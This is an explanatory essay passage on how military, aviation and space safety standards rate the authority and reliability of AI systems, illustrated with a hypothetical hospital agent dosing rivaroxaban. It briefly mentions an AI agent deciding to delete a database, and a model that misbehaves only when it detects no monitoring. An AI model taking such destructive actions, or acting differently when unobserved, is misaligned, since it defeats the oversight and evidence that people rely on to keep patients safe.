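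After finishing the required work, engineers use the results to judge the remaining risk. The standard's example criteria are based on how many independent safeguards or human actions would stand between a software defect and a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is high if there are none, serious if there is one, medium if there are two and low if there are three.

This approach is useful when developers can't count failures before a system is used. A missile's launch software may control only a few actual launches, so its developers can't wait for 30,000 launches without an error. But they can examine the design, inject faults and add a physical switch that blocks an accidental launch.

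Like safety integrity levels for software, though, the index mostly describes how carefully people built and tested the program. A hospital couldn't tell from an index of 1 whether the agent met its limit on wrong doses.

The work also suits conventional programs better than AI models. An engineer learns little about what a neural network will do by reading the code that runs it, because the network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned from data. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes a US Army safety office's plans to adapt the severity criteria, the control categories and the levels of rigour for AI. The slides also list AI among the topics for 882F.

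Mutuel recommends supplementing the usual analysis with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for ways a system can cause harm even if no part of it fails. Analysts ask whether an action could be dangerous if the system takes it, doesn't take it, takes it at the wrong time, continues it for too long, or stops it too soon. On the ward, they would consider a missed dose, an unnecessary one, a dose given before surgery, and a course of rivaroxaban that nobody stops. The method doesn't need a failure rate and can't produce one. Mutuel describes methods of this kind as only part of the solution.

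### Aviation and space

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), also classifies the human role and rates how critical an application is in separate steps. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, people and AI work as a team, and Level 3 is "advanced automation". According to mefby, an unofficial essay on the framework, the depth of much of the assurance work depends on both the level and the criticality.

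EASA has adapted assurance work to machine learning through what it calls *learning assurance*, which includes checking that the data used to train and test a model are correct and represent the conditions it will meet. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* also quotes the agency's proposal for "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and reports that it would prevent safety-related systems from learning continuously. Both restrictions make sense when failures are hard to predict. Limiting criticality keeps AI out of functions whose failure could cause the worst accidents while evidence is scarce, and freezing the model helps keep old test results relevant.

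These rules are still in development. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA has proposed guidance for Levels 1 and 2 that would help companies meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment until August extends the work to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent.

Space agencies have another reason to separate the questions, because they can test a system on the ground for years before giving it any authority in orbit. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes autonomy levels, which usually define the roles of people and machines, from readiness levels, which describe how mature the technology is. It proposes separate nine-level scales for readiness and trust.

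The readiness scale runs from an idea to successful missions in several programs. The trust scale starts with a designer finding the concept acceptable. At level 5, an operator accepts and understands the system's performance in a simulation, and at level 9 the whole community of operators does so, even in conditions known to cause errors. People are overconfident if trust is much higher than readiness, and may leave a good system unused if trust is much lower.

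On the ward, a separate trust score could help the hospital spot lax review. If the pharmacists trust a new agent completely after one good week, they may be checking its orders less carefully than the hospital would expect from its procedures.

Neither axis includes the role itself, so *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes a separate scale for it, from 0 to 5. A Level 2 spacecraft can plan how to deal with a fault but must wait for ground control to start the repair. A Level 3 spacecraft can deal with faults alone but still needs approval for its mission plans. The scale also partly measures capability, since Level 2 requires better reasoning and planning than Level 1.

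The space scales don't set a failure rate. A docking system could reach the highest readiness level after successful missions in several programs, but even 30 dockings without a failure would support only the claim that it fails less than about one time in ten.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a good way to collect evidence before giving a system authority. Operators can let the system choose actions without carrying them out, then check its choices. NASA introduced AEGIS, which picks targets for scientific observations on Mars, this way. The software performed more and more of the planning steps before NASA let it carry out an observation. A hospital could similarly compare the agent's doses with the pharmacists' for months without sending any of the agent's orders.

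### One number at the end

MIL-STD-882E doesn't entirely avoid the problem with a single scale, because its matrix also combines control category and severity into one index. An index of 3 covers four combinations, and an index of 4 covers seven, so a manager who sees only the index can't tell whether the software acts alone or gives advice.

The index is less harmful than a level on a single scale because it determines only how much analysis and testing to do, not whether a person must approve each command. Engineers must already know whether approval is required to choose the control category. The standard also explicitly warns against confusing the index with risk.

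A defender of the matrix could add that the severity and the control category both stay on record, so engineers can revise one without redoing the other. Suppose the hospital gives the rivaroxaban agent enough independent safeguards to move it from category 2 to category 3. Its index changes from 1 to 2, but readers of the record can still see that the dose is as dangerous as before. If a safeguard later turns out not to work, the hospital knows which rating to change.

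This is a good reply, but it depends on people keeping the record and using it. The Department of Defense requires a hazard tracking system that covers risk assessments, safeguards and evidence that the safeguards work. The minimum list of fields doesn't include the control category, so a team would have to choose to add it. The department also requires someone with the right authority to accept the revised risk if later accidents or user feedback show that it is higher or lower than estimated.

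Whitford (2015) warns in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment* that teams often stop analysing a function once they have its index. They label the relevant requirements "safety" and test them. This provides, at best, the evidence needed for an index of 3, even if the function has an index of 1.

The matrix also gives teams an incentive to be optimistic about how well human reviewers catch errors. Smith suggests adding hardware controls or operator checks to lower the control category, which can save money on work like code analysis. Adding them is reasonable if they work. In Smith's examples, the software always fails and an operator misses the problem one time in 1,000, so the chance of an accident is one in 1,000, low enough for category 2. But the pharmacists in the pill-bottle trial missed 23% of the wrong drugs that the AI had approved. At that rate, the chance of an accident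 would be 230 times as high, in a range where Smith's method can't distinguish semi-autonomous software from autonomous software.

Ratings can't always be revised one at a time. A more reliable agent can make its reviewer less attentive, so a hospital that installs a better model should also remeasure the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer catches. Separate entries show which figures to check, but someone still has to know how one affects another.

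On balance, separating the ratings is an improvement because the information is still available when something changes. But for a manager who looks only at the index, the scheme only delays the loss of that information until the last step.

### Taking the highest of three scores

Srivastava and Sah, whose formula multiplies the chance of failure, the chance that a failure causes harm and the severity, keep reliability separate from authority. They then combine several parts of the human role into one automation level. They score three things from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more automation:

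- *Decision authority* is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves and 1 if the system decides.
- *Override* is higher when people are less able to overrule the system.
- *Detection* is higher when people take longer to notice a failure.

The automation level is the highest of the three scores. Srivastava and Sah compare this to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The rule is cautious because a system nobody can stop gets a high score even if people notice its failures immediately.

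Because the automation level is the highest of the three scores, it can hide improvements in the other two. Suppose the solo ward agent scores 1 for decision authority and 0.8 for both override and detection. The hospital then adds an alarm for unusual doses and a quick way to cancel them, which cuts the last two scores to 0.2. The automation level stays at 1, although patients are probably much safer. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would also leave the level unchanged, because the agent still decides to delete the database.

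The paper mentions the average and the product as alternatives. The average would fall from 0.87 to 0.47 in the ward example, and the product from 0.64 to 0.04. But the product would be zero if staff noticed every error instantly and had no way to stop any of them. None of the three rules works well in every case, which is a good reason to keep the separate scores.

The paper's example doesn't follow the rule that the highest score sets the automation level. The paper estimates that better oversight would have lowered Knight Capital's automation level to 0.3 and cut its trading loss by 83%, to about $74 million. This oversight includes an emergency stop and human approval of unusual orders. But human approval alone scores 0.5, so under the rule the level would be at least 0.5.

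### A one-page record for the ward agent

The hospital could put everything it needs for its decision on one page. The record below is an illustration with invented figures.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does this record cover? | Rivaroxaban orders for adults on one ward, using the current version of the agent |
| Who decides? | A pharmacist must sign every order, and the pharmacy's software rejects unsigned ones |
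| What can the reviewer catch? | At least 90% of wrong doses; she caught all 30 planted errors, including some based on wrong weights |
| How severe is a failure? | A wrong dose could cause fatal bleeding |
| What failure rate can the hospital tolerate? | One wrong dose reaching a patient per 100,000 orders, so the agent may get at most one in 10,000 wrong |
| What evidence does it have? | 12,000 orders in a row without an error, which supports an error rate below one in 4,000 |
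| What happens next? | A second pharmacist also checks every order until the agent reaches 30,000 orders without an error |

The record shows the evidence isn't good enough yet. At 500 orders a day, the agent needs another 36 days without a mistake. Until then, the second pharmacist has to catch at least 60% of the errors the first one misses.

It also shows what to reconsider when something changes:

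- If the hospital lets the agent act alone, the catch rate and the agent's permitted error rate change, but the severity and the limit on wrong doses reaching patients stay the same.
- If the supplier installs a new model, the hospital needs new evidence. It should also plant new errors, because the new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot.
- If the agent moves to docusate, the severity and the tolerated failure rate change.

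The ward can use a failure rate because it handles many similar orders. For a rarely used system, the evidence line could instead list the analyses engineers have completed and the independent safeguards they have tested. A model that misbehaves only when it detects no monitoring would be a problem for either kind of evidence.

### What separate records cost

Recording authority and required reliability separately takes more judgement. Someone at the hospital has to defend the limit of one wrong dose in 100,000, which is uncomfortable because it accepts that some patients will get the wrong dose. With a vague "level 3", everyone can avoid discussing this. Detailed standards also leave plenty to judgement. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticizes the military standard for giving little detail about which safeguards suit each level of risk, and proposes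 borrowing from the car standard.

The paperwork can also grow quickly. If each of the hospital's forty tools has three uses, the hospital needs 120 records. EASA's guidance for its first two levels runs to 283 pages, and the US armed services wrote a separate guide to the software work under MIL-STD-882E (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E*, 2018). The hospital can keep records for harmless tools very short. MIL-STD-882E similarly requires no further safety analysis once engineers have established that software has no safety impact.

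The recorded figures can look more certain than they are. If the pharmacist had missed one of the 30 planted errors, the hospital could be 95% confident only that she catches at least about 85% of errors. The agent's permitted error rate would then fall from one in 10,000 to about one in 15,000, and the agent would need about another month of testing. A hospital should therefore record how it got each figure.

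These schemes fit general-purpose models worst, because such models have no fixed use. The same chatbot may recommend a film, explain how to vote and suggest a dose of rivaroxaban. Its developer can't give one severity rating for all of these uses and doesn't know who will check the answers. A rating based on the worst plausible use would treat every film recommendation as potentially fatal, and one based on ordinary use would be too low for the dose.

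The developer and its customers could divide the record. The developer would describe what the model can do and how it performed in tests, and the hospital would fill in the human role, the severity and the tolerated failure rate for its own use. This could work for the ward agent, because the hospital knows what the agent is for. It works much less well for someone at home who asks a public chatbot about a dose, because nobody has filled in the customer's part of the record. Mutuel sees a similar difficulty in the Army, where existing methods of hazard analysis may not suit AI systems whose uses are flexible or uncertain.
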